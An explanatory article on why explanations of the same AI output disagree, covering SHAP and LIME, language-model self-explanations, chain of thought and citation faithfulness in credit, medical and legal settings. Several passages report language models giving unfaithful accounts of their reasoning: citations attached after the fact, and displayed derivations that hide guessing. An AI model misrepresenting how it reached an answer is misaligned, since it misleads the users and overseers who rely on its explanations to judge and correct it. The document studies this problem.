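# Explanation disagreement as a safety concern in medical, legal and financial uses of language models

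## What does it mean for two explanations of the same output to disagree?

Two explanations of the same output from an AI system disagree when they differ on which factors mattered, how those factors rank in importance, whether each factor counted for or against the output, or what reasoning produced it. This disagreement becomes a safety concern when people rely on the explanation to decide whether to trust the output, as a doctor might with a suggested diagnosis, a lawyer with a proposed reading of a clause, or a lender with a credit decision.

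In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on German Credit, a public dataset of loan applicants, and examined its confident refusal of an applicant they call Alice. They ran the same explanation program on that refusal twice. The first run ranked the credit amount, existing credit lines and the loan's duration highest, while the second ranked savings, the checking account and credit history highest. The two lists have no item in common, even though Alice's file, the classifier and its decision were the same in both runs. Someone advising Alice from the first list would probably suggest a smaller or shorter loan, whereas the obvious advice from the second is to save more.

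Most of the precise vocabulary for disagreement comes from work on systems like Alice's classifier, which sorts rows of a table. Large language models, which learn from large collections of text and generate text in reply, are explained in other ways too, and the vocabulary fits those explanations less well.

### The explanations a user may meet

*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) reviews a scheme with four ways of explaining a single output: feature attribution, natural-language explanation, chain of thought, and grounding in retrieved sources.

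A feature attribution gives each input (a word, a lab value, an income figure) a score for its contribution to the output. SHAP, the method behind Alice's two lists, averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs. Suppose a lender's model gives the average applicant a 30% chance of refusal. Knowing only that this applicant once went bankrupt raises the figure to 60%, knowing only that her income is low raises it to 40%, and knowing both raises it to 80%. The bankruptcy adds 30 points if it is considered first and 40 if it is considered second, so its SHAP score is the average, 35. Low income adds 10 or 20, so its score is 15. The two scores add up to 50 points, the difference between this applicant's chance of refusal and the average applicant's.

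SHAP simulates not knowing a feature by replacing its value with values from other people's records and averaging the model's outputs. An exact calculation needs $2^{d-1}$ combinations for each of $d$ features, or 32,768 per feature for the 16 features in Hwang and colleagues' version of German Credit. Practical versions therefore use a sample, and different samples can rank the features differently.

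LIME, the other method that recurs in this literature, approximates the system's behaviour near one case with a linear model. It makes many slightly altered copies of the case, records the system's output for each, and fits the linear model to these results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the scores.

A self-explanation consists of the reasons a language model writes for its own answer, before or after giving it. Chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. A user may see both, or only a tidied version of the reasoning.

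Cited sources come from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component fetches documents and the language model drafts an answer from them with citations attached. Readers can open a cited document to check whether it supports the sentence, but this doesn't show whether the model used the document, even though a citation looks like the most checkable kind of explanation.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

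That gap between support and use is an instance of the more general distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. Faithfulness is how far an explanation reports what actually drove the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, judge language models' self-explanations to be highly plausible but questionably faithful. One reason they give is that the model writes its explanation by the same process that produced the answer, with no separate access to a record of how the answer came about.

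Under the causal definition of faithfulness in *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), a cited document must have influenced the statement it accompanies. A model can instead answer from its training and then attach a document that happens to fit. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization and found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control that the earlier method lacked and put the figure at roughly one in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. The two studies used different set-ups, so the lower figure is not evidence of progress. Khan and Bhuyan also found that training search agents to answer correctly did not make their citations more faithful.

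An explanation can also be faithful yet differ from the one a human would give. In a case from *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), a small model had to judge, in Arabic, whether a short text supports the claim that Cairo is the capital of Egypt. The model cited the few words that name Cairo as the capital. Masking those words changed its verdict to "not enough info", so the output did depend on them. A human annotator had marked a longer passage that included some geography, and the overlap between the two selections scored only 0.33. A plausibility measure based on resemblance to human reasons would therefore give this faithful explanation a low score.

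Plausibility also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots its flawed reasoning.

Two explanations can both be faithful to the model and still differ because they answer different questions about it, and two unfaithful explanations can match. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a study of whether the inner workings of a network admit a single explanation, draws on the philosophy of science to argue that several explanations can coexist without conflict when they serve different goals or simplify at different levels. It therefore counts two explanations as conflicting only when they share a goal and a kind of simplification. Hwang and colleagues point out that changing the population SHAP uses to fill in missing feature values changes the quantity it estimates,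 so two SHAP lists may be correct answers to slightly different questions. An applicant who receives only the lists cannot tell whether this is why they differ.

### Disagreement about the answer is something else

Answer disagreement means that two outputs give different answers to the same question, whatever their explanations. Answer disagreement and explanation disagreement can occur separately, and studies of human annotators show this more clearly than most work on models. In natural language inference, a standard task, annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) describes an item on which three annotators all chose "contradiction" but gave different types of reason. One of them reasoned from something the text did not mention, and a fourth annotator gave the same type of reason but chose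 "neutral".

With language models, disagreement between explanations is easily confused with disagreement between answers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked models what probability words such as "possible" convey, with and without a request to explain. Explaining mostly made the answers more consistent across trials, but for several frontier models the spread of answers for "possible" rose sharply. One model's written explanations showed that it interpreted the same instruction in incompatible ways from trial to trial. In several trials, it estimated the probability that the prompt itself was natural language. To isolate explanation disagreement, a study has to compare only runs that end in the same answer.

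### Where the two explanations come from

With the answer held constant, the conflicts differ in what produced the second explanation.

The best-studied case is applying two explanation methods to the same model output, such as using LIME and SHAP to explain one loan refusal. Each method simplifies the model differently, so the user can see two different rankings of the factors in the decision.

A self-explanation can also conflict with an attribution. A bank's assistant might write that income decided the case while SHAP ranks the loan amount first. This can happen even when the prose is supposed to report the scores, because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues warn, a language model turning attribution scores into sentences may omit factors, over-interpret them or invent causal claims. Two forms of self-explanation can also disagree with each other. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity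 Resolution?* (2026) studied models that decide whether two records describe the same thing. It compared the importance scores the models gave with the changes to the record that they said would alter the decision. For every model tested, the two matched only weakly at the level of individual words. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) looks for a related mismatch, where a model guesses in its internal reasoning and then displays an explanation that reads like a careful derivation of the same answer.

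Repeated runs of one model, as in Alice's case, need no second method at all. Hwang and colleagues treat each explanation as one draw from a distribution. Write $Q$ for the full recipe (data, task, type of model, explanation method and applicant), and $\delta(\phi,\phi')$ for the distance between two explanations drawn from it. Their condition for "explanation multiplicity" is

$$\Pr[\delta(\phi,\phi') > \tau \mid Q] \ge \alpha,$$

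so two draws must differ by more than a threshold $\tau$ at least a share $\alpha$ of the time. One odd pair of runs is not enough. The recipe includes training the model, so they vary the randomness of the training and the randomness of the explainer separately to see which one contributes more.

Two different models may also give the same answer for different reasons. Model multiplicity is the existence of several models that are about equally accurate but decide, or explain, individual cases differently. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) defines it as requiring that the models stay within a set tolerance of each other on every chosen performance measure and differ by more than a set amount on some measure of behaviour. Their explanations can conflict without either being wrong, because each can be true of its own model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*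 (2026) offers some evidence that this happens. It paired models from different families that had given the same answer, and tested how well a predictor could guess one model's answer to an altered question. The predictor did better with that model's own explanation than with the other model's. If the paired models had given different answers, the predictor might have done better just from knowing the model's original answer.

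In the last arrangement, a single text contradicts itself. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) applies a strict test, counting a contradiction only if two specific passages about the same object, quantity or conclusion, under the same conditions, cannot both be true and the response neither withdraws one nor marks it as an alternative. In one of its examples, a response identifies an artifact as a bronze *zun* but gives "bronze *ding*" as its final answer. *PRMBench* (2025), a test set for programs that grade reasoning step by step, uses a looser test that counts any step that conflicts with another in the chain. The stricter test suits the explanation a client or patient receives, because a chain of thought may legitimately try an idea and drop it.

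### How data scientists define disagreement

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) based the most widely used definition of disagreement on half-hour interviews with 25 data scientists at three American companies in technology and financial services. All 25 used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work, and 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction. Twenty-one of the 25 (84%) had often met explanations that disagreed, but this figure does not measure the share of predictions on which explanations conflict.

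When asked what counts as a disagreement between explanations, 21 of the 25 interviewees named a difference in the set of top features. They called these features "the most critical piece of information" they take from an explanation, and they typically look at the top five to ten. Nineteen named a difference in the direction of a feature's effect, 18 a difference in the order of the top features, and 16 a difference in the relative order of particular features they care about, such as salary and credit score. One interviewee recalled a loan denial where bankruptcy pushed towards denial in one explanation and against it in another. The interviewee saw the first explanation as a reason to trust the model and the second as a reason not to.

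Twenty-four of the 25 participants (96%) thought importance values were not directly comparable across methods, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of a predicted probability. That objection does not apply when both explanations come from SHAP, but Hwang and colleagues found that even then, the usual straight-line distance between two sets of scores can be small while the top-ranked features change places.

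The definition reflects the views of a small sample of people who build and check models for a living, recruited through the mailing lists of explainability groups. A doctor or a loan officer might count different cases as disagreement.

### Four formulas and a worked loan

Krishna and colleagues turned the interview answers into six measures, on all of which a lower value means stronger disagreement. Four of them look at the top $k$ features of each explanation, ranked by the size of the score regardless of its sign. Let $C$ be the set of features that appear in the top $k$ of both explanation $E_a$ and explanation $E_b$. Let $R(E,f)$ be the rank of feature $f$ in explanation $E$, and $S(E,f)$ its sign. Then

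$$\text{Feature agreement} = \frac{|C|}{k}$$

$$\text{Rank agreement} = \frac{|\{f \in C : R(E_a,f)=R(E_b,f)\}|}{k}$$

$$\text{Sign agreement} = \frac{|\{f \in C : S(E_a,f)=S(E_b,f)\}|}{k}$$

$$\text{Signed rank agreement} = \frac{|\{f \in C : R(E_a,f)=R(E_b,f) \text{ and } S(E_a,f)=S(E_b,f)\}|}{k}$$

In an invented loan refusal with $k = 3$, a plus sign means that the feature pushed towards refusal, and a minus sign means that it pushed towards approval.

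| Rank | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bankruptcy (+) | Debt-to-income ratio (+) |
| 2 | Debt-to-income ratio (+) | Bankruptcy (−) |
| 3 | Income (−) | Loan amount (+) |

Bankruptcy and the debt-to-income ratio appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Of those two, only the debt-to-income ratio has the same sign in both, so sign agreement is 1/3. Neither has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 0. Signed rank agreement is also 0, because it counts only features with the same position and sign in both lists. Alice's two lists score 0 on all four measures because they share no features.

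The remaining two measures apply to features that the user chooses, wherever they fall in the ranking. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient between the two explanations' orderings of those features, which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of pairs of chosen features that the two explanations put in the same order. In the example above, a lender who chose only bankruptcy and the debt-to-income ratio would get a rank correlation of −1 and a pairwise rank agreement of 0, since the two features swap places.

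The choice of $k$ alone can change these numbers substantially. In the worked example, feature agreement is 0 at $k = 1$, 1 at $k = 2$ and 2/3 at $k = 3$. Feature agreement is also inflated when a dataset has few features. Krishna and colleagues used $k = 5$ on COMPAS, a seven-feature dataset of criminal defendants, and any two sets of five drawn from seven share at least three members. Feature agreement there cannot fall below 0.6, and two random lists would average about 0.71. Hwang and colleagues address this by comparing the distances they measured with distances between randomized rankings.

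Rank agreement can overstate disagreement. If two features have almost equal scores, a trivial change can swap their ranks, and both then count as full mismatches. Krishna and colleagues describe a softer version that gives credit for near misses, and they found somewhat less disagreement with such variants.

### What the measures miss in prose

All six measures take a list of scored features as input. A self-explanation is a paragraph, so someone must first extract the factors from it. Even if the extraction is perfect, the extracted factors can fail to show how two explanations disagree.

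Two explanations of the same loan refusal can both give the applicant's recent rise in income as the main reason and still disagree. In one, the rise is a one-off bonus, so her normal income cannot cover the repayments. In the other, the rise is permanent, but the loan is too large because she asked for the most her new salary could cover. The top factor has the same rank and sign in both, so all four top-$k$ measures return 1 at $k = 1$. Yet the explanations' premises cannot both be true, and they lead to different advice. If the rise was a bonus, waiting a year and showing the same salary will not help her, whereas if it is permanent, a smaller loan might be approved now.

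Real model outputs show parts of this pattern. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), one model judged the same excuse, involving a trainer who could not continue a training session, in five languages. In English and Chinese, the model accepted the excuse because the trainer was overworked and needed rest. In Arabic, it rejected the excuse because the trainer could not continue, so both the explanation and the answer differed. The Russian response is a clearer example of disagreement in explanation alone, since it accepted the excuse, as the English one did, but attributed the break to the trainer's inefficiency.

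Human explanations often diverge in this way, mostly without harm. *LiTEx* (2025) sorted the written reasons for 1,002 natural language inference items into eight types of reasoning. Each item had three explanations for the same label, and for 613 items (61.2%) those explanations used more than one type. In one example, two annotators highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One reasoned that people do not usually wear the two together, and the other reasoned that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Both can be right, so the explanations differ without conflicting, and a count of shared highlights would not detect the difference.

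For prose, a useful test is similar to the one in *Beyond Correctness*, but applied to two texts instead of one. The reader finds a claim in each explanation about the same thing under the same conditions, then judges whether both could be true. This judgement is harder to automate than counting. Two trained people who sorted explanations with the *LiTEx* scheme agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). GPT-4o, given the same scheme and two examples per type, matched the human label 58% of the time, and a small model trained for the task reached 70%. Newer models may do better, but until someone measures that, any rate of prose disagreement from an automatic judge will include an unknown share of the judge's own mistakes.

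## How often do explanations disagree, and why?

How often explanations disagree depends on the methods, the measure and the number of features. But on text, two methods rarely rank an input's words in the same order of importance.

### Measurements from before the chatbots

The standard early figures come from Krishna and colleagues, who ran six explanation methods on eight predictive models and four datasets: COMPAS, German Credit, a collection of news text and a set of photographs. Two of the methods, LIME and KernelSHAP (a sampling version of SHAP), alter the input and record the change in output. The other four use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes. The plain gradient method reports that rate, and SmoothGrad averages it over slightly noisy copies of the input. Gradient×Input multiplies the rate by the input's value, and Integrated Gradients adds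 it up along a path from a baseline input to the real one.

Explanations agreed least on the news texts. A small neural network sorted the texts into four topics, and Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words of each explanation, about a quarter of an average text. For most pairs of methods, rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1, so at most about one position in the top 11 held the same word in both lists. Feature agreement, which ignores order, reached 0.61 for the plain gradient and Gradient×Input, compared with an average of 0.25 expected for two random lists.

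On COMPAS, which has seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, meaning that the two methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. We can't tell from this count how common such defendants were. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has more features.

The highest agreement was on the photographs, but so was some of the lowest. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches of each image, had a rank correlation of about 0.90. The correlation was only 0.001 for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the units matters. This is plausible, but the two comparisons also used different methods, so the effect of unit size can't be separated from the effect of method.

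### Language models explaining their own answers

*Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) applied the same measures to ChatGPT. The model classified 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and gave every word an importance score from −1 to 1. The study compared these self-explanations with LIME and with occlusion, which removes one word at a time and records the change in the model's stated confidence. Every pair of explanations disagreed strongly, but no method was clearly better than the others across five tests of faithfulness.

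Some of that disagreement probably arises because ChatGPT's scores were coarse. When it wrote its explanation before its classification, it used fewer than three distinct importance scores per sentence, although the average sentence had 18 words. Its confidence scores were also coarse. Its confidence was 0.90 for "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever", fell to 0.80 when "ever" and "greatest" were removed, and was still 0.80 when little more than "One of the, movies" remained. Occlusion scores each word by how much removing it changes the confidence, so it gave 83% of words a score of exactly zero in this set-up, and any ranking of those tied words is arbitrary.

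The prompts may have added to the disagreement. In them, −1 meant negative sentiment and 1 meant positive, so ChatGPT could meet the request by scoring how positive each word sounds, whereas occlusion measures the word's effect on the output.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study, covering over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two small open models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). Each model answered multiple-choice questions and wrote five explanations of each answer, with some randomness in the wording. An attribution method scored how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and to each explanation. The study used the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores to measure how far the answer and the explanation depended on the same words.

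The average correlation was between 0.11 and 0.22 with LIME as the attribution method, depending on the model and question set, and between 0.39 and 0.46 with Integrated Gradients. The choice of method therefore made more difference than the choice of model or questions. A correlation of 1 would be unrealistic, since a paragraph of explanation has to draw on more of the question than a short answer does. The measure also tracks the words that influenced the explanation, which may not be the words it cites as reasons. Still, the LIME figures are low, and the mismatch is not apparent from reading the explanations. Three annotators gave a sample of explanations from the unmodified models an average plausibility rating of 2.92 out of 3. The correlation also did not help to spot errors, since with LIME it differed by at most 0.011 between right and wrong answers.

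Admoni and colleagues used LIME and Integrated Gradients separately to judge whether an explanation fits its answer. They also checked how often the two methods chose the same explanation, out of the five, as the best match. The methods agreed on about 20% of 10,880 questions, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five explanations would produce about the same figures, so the methods' rankings were close to unrelated, although Admoni and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate.

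Comparable measurements on current models appear scarce. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* tested ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4.6 alongside Llama 3.1 on ten record-matching datasets. It found that self-explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful. External methods, including one related to LIME, did considerably better but required much more computation. One of the three prompt styles asked for step-by-step reasoning, but this doesn't isolate the effect of the long built-in reasoning many current models use.

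*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Models had to edit an input so that their own answer would change, and larger models succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. This suggests that some self-explanations become more faithful with scale, but it does not show whether two explanations from the same large model would agree.

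### Methods can differ without either being wrong

Much of the disagreement between attribution methods needs no error to explain it. Suppose that a model scores how negative a film review is, and that only two words matter to it, "not" and "bad". Write $f(1,0)$ for the score of a review with "not" alone, $f(0,1)$ for one with "bad" alone, and so on. Let

$$f(0,0)=0,\quad f(1,0)=1,\quad f(0,1)=1,\quad f(1,1)=0.5.$$

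"Not" and "bad" each make the review look negative on their own, but together they make it look only lukewarm, with a score of 0.5. How much did "not" contribute to that score?

Removing "not" raises the score from 0.5 to 1, so by that method the word's effect is $f(1,1)-f(0,1)=-0.5$. It made the review less negative. The Shapley value, the quantity that SHAP estimates, averages the word's effect over both orders in which the words could arrive:

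$$\phi_{\text{not}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[f(1,0)-f(0,0)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[f(1,1)-f(0,1)] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1)+\tfrac{1}{2}(-0.5) = +0.25.$$

By this method, "not" made the review more negative. Both numbers are correct by their own definitions. Removal measures the effect of deleting "not" from this review, while the Shapley value measures the word's share of the 0.5-point difference between a review with "not bad" and one with neither word. A reader who takes +0.25 to mean that deleting "not" would make the review less negative is misreading the Shapley value. A conflict between two explanations therefore doesn't, by itself, show that either is wrong.

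Explanations from a single method can also disagree when its settings change. If SHAP's baseline, its stand-in for missing features, is a review that already contains "bad", the Shapley value of "not" becomes −0.5. LIME's score for "not" depends on how much weight it gives to copies of the review with words removed. The score is +0.25 if all four versions of the review count equally, and 0 if each removed word halves a copy's weight. It approaches −0.5 as the weight on the copy with the most words removed shrinks towards zero.

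| Method | Setting | Score for "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | none | −0.5 |
| Shapley value | baseline has neither word | +0.25 |
| Shapley value | baseline has "bad" | −0.5 |
| LIME | all versions count equally | +0.25 |
| LIME | weight halves with each removed word | 0 |

The explanations disagree because the two words interact. If their effects added up, so that "not bad" scored 2, every row of the table would read +1. Such interactions are common in language, and also in medicine and credit, where the meaning of one value often depends on another. Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement for a neural network was similar to, or stronger than, disagreement for logistic regression, a simpler model with less room for interactions. This is consistent with interactions causing disagreement, though they attributed the result to complexity in general.

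Some pairs of methods would disagree even without interactions. On COMPAS, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but every pairing across those two groups disagreed strongly. This split follows from the formulas. In a model that multiplies each feature $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$ and adds the results, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad both return $w_j$, while Gradient×Input returns $w_jx_j$, as does Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. For a defendant with no prior convictions, "prior convictions" could therefore rank first under the plain gradient, because the model is very sensitive to that number, and last under Gradient×Input, because a value of zero adds nothing to the score.

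Unlike the other causes, sampling error can be reduced with more computation. It contributed to the two conflicting lists for Alice's loan refusal. It can't account for much of the disagreement Krishna and colleagues found, because they raised the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably, or used far more samples than earlier work recommends.

### Equally good models, different reasons

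When several models are equally good, a situation called model multiplicity, the explanation a person receives also depends on which one is deployed.

Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, measured this effect on three public datasets of credit and insurance customers. For each dataset, they trained the best design 100 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Separately, they kept the best 36 of 1,224 models with various designs and settings. They computed Shapley-based explanations for 1,000 people under every model, using the same samples each time so that two models that behaved identically would receive identical explanations.

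| Share of model pairs, averaged over people | Only the seed differs | Designs and settings differ |
|---|---|---|
| Top three reasons or their directions differ | 36–72% | 60–84% |
| A top-three reason reverses direction | 0.2–8% | 7–47% |

Changing only the random seed gave people a different set of main reasons in at least a third of comparisons. Outright reversals were much rarer, unless the designs differed too. Disagreement also depended on the baseline. On one credit card dataset, replacing the average customer with a sample of real customers lowered seed-only disagreement from 72% to 51%.

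These figures include pairs of models that reached different decisions, so they mix disagreement about answers with disagreement about explanations. With half of all applicants accepted, models disagreed about the decision in 4% to 13% of cases. Subtracting all of those cases from the lowest figure in the table would still leave more than a fifth of comparisons in which the models reached the same decision for different main reasons. Uncertainty about the prediction was also not a reliable guide to uncertainty about the explanation, and the two were practically uncorrelated on two of the three datasets.

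Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, found something similar for text. They trained 100 versions of CamemBERT, a small French language model, to tell news from opinion, again changing only the seed. For eight of ten test articles, all 100 versions gave the same label. The explanation method traces the output back through the network. It always returns the same scores for the same model and text, so any variation in the explanations came from training.

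Bogaert and colleagues correlated each explanation with the average of all the others. The correlations were between 0.6 and 0.8 for news and between 0.4 and 0.5 for opinion pieces. These are higher than the correlations between individual explanations would be, because averaging cancels out individual differences. If all pairs were equally similar, a correlation of 0.45 with the average would correspond to about 0.2 between two explanations, and 0.7 would correspond to about 0.5.

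In the study, about 40 people also labeled the same articles and highlighted the words that had persuaded them. Their choices varied too, though they agreed with each other more than the models did on the single most important word. The models' explanations weren't more variable in every respect. CamemBERT sorts text and doesn't write answers, so the exact figures may not apply to a chatbot.

### Random wording and reasons made to order

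One cause specific to language models is that most systems choose each word partly at random, so the same model can justify the same answer in several ways. In an example from Admoni and colleagues, a model chose "windy" as the answer to a question about sails. One of its explanations was that wind fills sails. Another was about calm seas, which has little to do with choosing "windy". Averaged over a set of commonsense questions, the best of five explanations had a LIME correlation of 0.32 with the answer, and the worst had 0.05. A user who sees only one explanation doesn't know whether it is closer to the best or the worst.

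Fixing the randomness would make the text repeatable but would not make it faithful. Huang and colleagues always had ChatGPT pick the most likely next word, and its explanations still differed from those produced by LIME and occlusion. They also gave it worked examples with precise importance scores. When an example gave the word "the" a score of 0.163, ChatGPT tended to give "the" the same score in new sentences, copying the example instead of measuring the word's effect. In the record-matching study, models also had to describe how they had arrived at their importance scores, and different models gave largely inconsistent accounts.

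Asking a model to explain its answer can change the answer. In Huang and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT classified 92% of reviews correctly when it gave only a label, 88% when it explained itself afterwards and 85% when it explained itself first. The researchers therefore treated each prompt as a separate model. A self-explanation from one prompt and an attribution computed under another may be explanations of two different systems.

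### Why most conflicts are hard to settle

Conflicts between explanations are hard to resolve because the true explanation of a complex model's output is usually unknown. Krishna and colleagues note that this rules out the most direct way of checking an explanation. Researchers instead rely on indirect tests, such as removing the words that an explanation ranks highly and seeing whether the output changes. But each test depends on a particular definition of importance. In Huang and colleagues' study, occlusion scored best on the test that removes only the top-ranked word and checks whether the label flips. They point out that this was nearly guaranteed, because occlusion ranks words by how much their removal changes the output.

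There are also mathematical limits on what attributions can reveal. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods with two properties that SHAP and Integrated Gradients share. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the gap between this output and the average output over the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

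When features don't interact, linearity requires that each feature get the score it would get on its own. Completeness ties the score to a baseline that may be far from the case being explained.

A model might estimate a patient's risk from one lab value. If the risk is 20% at the baseline value and 70% at the patient's value, the lab value must receive a score of +50 points. The score is the same whether the risk is still rising at the patient's value or has already peaked and is falling, so the doctor can't tell from it whether a higher reading would raise or lower the risk.

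In general, suppose a rising model and a falling model have the same attribution $\phi$, and let $h(\phi)$ be the probability that someone who sees $\phi$ concludes that the output is falling. That person is right about the rising model with probability $1-h(\phi)$ and about the falling one with probability $h(\phi)$. These probabilities always add up to 1, the same total as for someone who flips a coin. Most of the theorem's proof shows that such pairs exist for every complete and linear method, as long as the class of possible models is about as flexible as ordinary neural networks.

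The theorem is about guarantees, and an attribution may still be informative about a particular model. But Bilodeau and colleagues found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets, so the problem isn't confined to contrived cases. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models or to explanations in prose. It also assumes inputs that can take many values, so it doesn't directly cover a word that is either present or absent.

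Correlated features are a separate obstacle to agreement. If gross income and net income carry almost the same information, one accurate model may rely on gross income and another on net income. Brunet and colleagues show for a simple linear model that the more strongly two features are correlated, the more room equally good models have to give a feature opposite signs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, uses a similar observation to prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (meaning that it puts every feature in order) at once. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change when the model changes, so one that stays the same must misdescribe one of the models unless it declines to rank the two incomes against each other.

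*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that a single group of correlated features is enough to make scores for individual features fail, even when the function is very simple. It proposes scoring groups instead. In the film review, the phrase "not bad" would get one score of +0.5, which would not be divided between the words.

A conflict between explanations is much easier to settle by asking what the model would do than by asking which factor mattered most. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. If one explanation of a suggested diagnosis cites the patient's age and another doesn't mention it, a tester can change the age and see whether the diagnosis changes. The tester needs to run a language model many times with each age, because a single change of answer could be chance. Even if the diagnosis stays the same across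 those runs, age may still have contributed, because the symptoms alone could be enough to produce the same answer.

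## Is disagreement between explanations a danger, a warning or neither?

Conflicts between explanations are common and hard to settle, which looks dangerous wherever people rely on explanations to decide what to do. The argument goes like this:

1. People act on explanations of a model's output.
2. When two explanations of the same output are incompatible, at least one of them is a false account of the model.
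3. The people acting on them can't tell which one is false.
4. So some of them will act on a false account.

The opening premise is hard to dispute in law and lending. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) found that European rules call for explanations of automated decisions mainly to build trust and to let people act, for example by contesting a decision or doing better next time. Both purposes assume that the explanations are true. A loan applicant who waits a year for a raise because of a false explanation may be refused again.

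Acting on a false explanation doesn't always do harm. A doctor who accepts a correct diagnosis for a reason the model didn't use still treats the patient correctly. Harm is more likely when the explanation itself guides the next step, or when it persuades the doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis. A single false explanation can do the same damage even when no other explanation conflicts with it. Disagreement between explanations is a sign that something may be wrong, and people can notice it without knowing the true explanation.

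### When both explanations are true

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that one of the two explanations must be false. The two methods that gave "not" opposite scores in "not bad", for instance, were both correct. Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that a complicated model usually has no single true internal reason for a decision. They say that asking whether a LIME or a SHAP explanation is more correct is like asking which of two ways of sorting the same data into groups is more correct.

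A weaker form of the argument still holds. If two explanations answer different questions, perhaps only one of them answers the question the reader has in mind, and the reader usually doesn't know which. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change. SHAP may correctly attribute most of the gap between her risk and the average applicant's to her income, yet a raise may still leave the decision unchanged. The remedy in this case is to tell her what the SHAP list measures, since the list itself doesn't need correcting.

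Readers can also mistake an explanation of the model for an explanation of the world. In an example from Bordt and colleagues, smoking causes a patient's disease, but the model's data contain only facts such as age and blood pressure. An explanation that cites age may then describe the model correctly but be wrong about what caused the disease.

This defence applies less well to written explanations. One explanation called the rise in income a bonus and another called it permanent, so at least one of them was wrong.

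### How a conflict can cause harm

A user who sees both explanations may choose between them for a bad reason. In a survey by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses from data scientists relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or showed no way of deciding. In their 2024 review, *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues also mention people choosing a method because it is popular.

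Many users see only one explanation and never learn that another run or method would have given different reasons. Bove and colleagues list hiding the disagreement as one possible solution. Hiding it spares users some confusion but doesn't correct a false explanation. Chatbot users don't see conflicts by default, because a chatbot gives a second explanation only if somebody asks for one.

The party that supplies the explanation may also have a stake in which one the user sees. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as a company developing a diagnostic tool with the doctors who will use it, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to an applicant who may contest it. The company benefits from the most helpful explanation, but the bank benefits from the one hardest to challenge. With a common type of model, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual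 explanations (statements of what change would have reversed the decision) for each person in the German Credit dataset, so a bank would have many to choose from. A provider can exploit this freedom deliberately, and Hinns, Goethals and colleagues found in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) that outside auditors can rarely detect it.

Conflicting explanations can make people give up on a system that works. According to Bove and colleagues, users who see unstable explanations may reject the whole system or take the instability as proof that it is unfair. Rejecting the system is a loss only if its outputs were useful. Still, showing people both explanations reveals the disagreement but invites arbitrary choices and distrust.

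### The case for many explanations

Some researchers think it is a mistake to search for one right explanation. Li (2026) argues in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, and that a set of explanations can do better than a single one.

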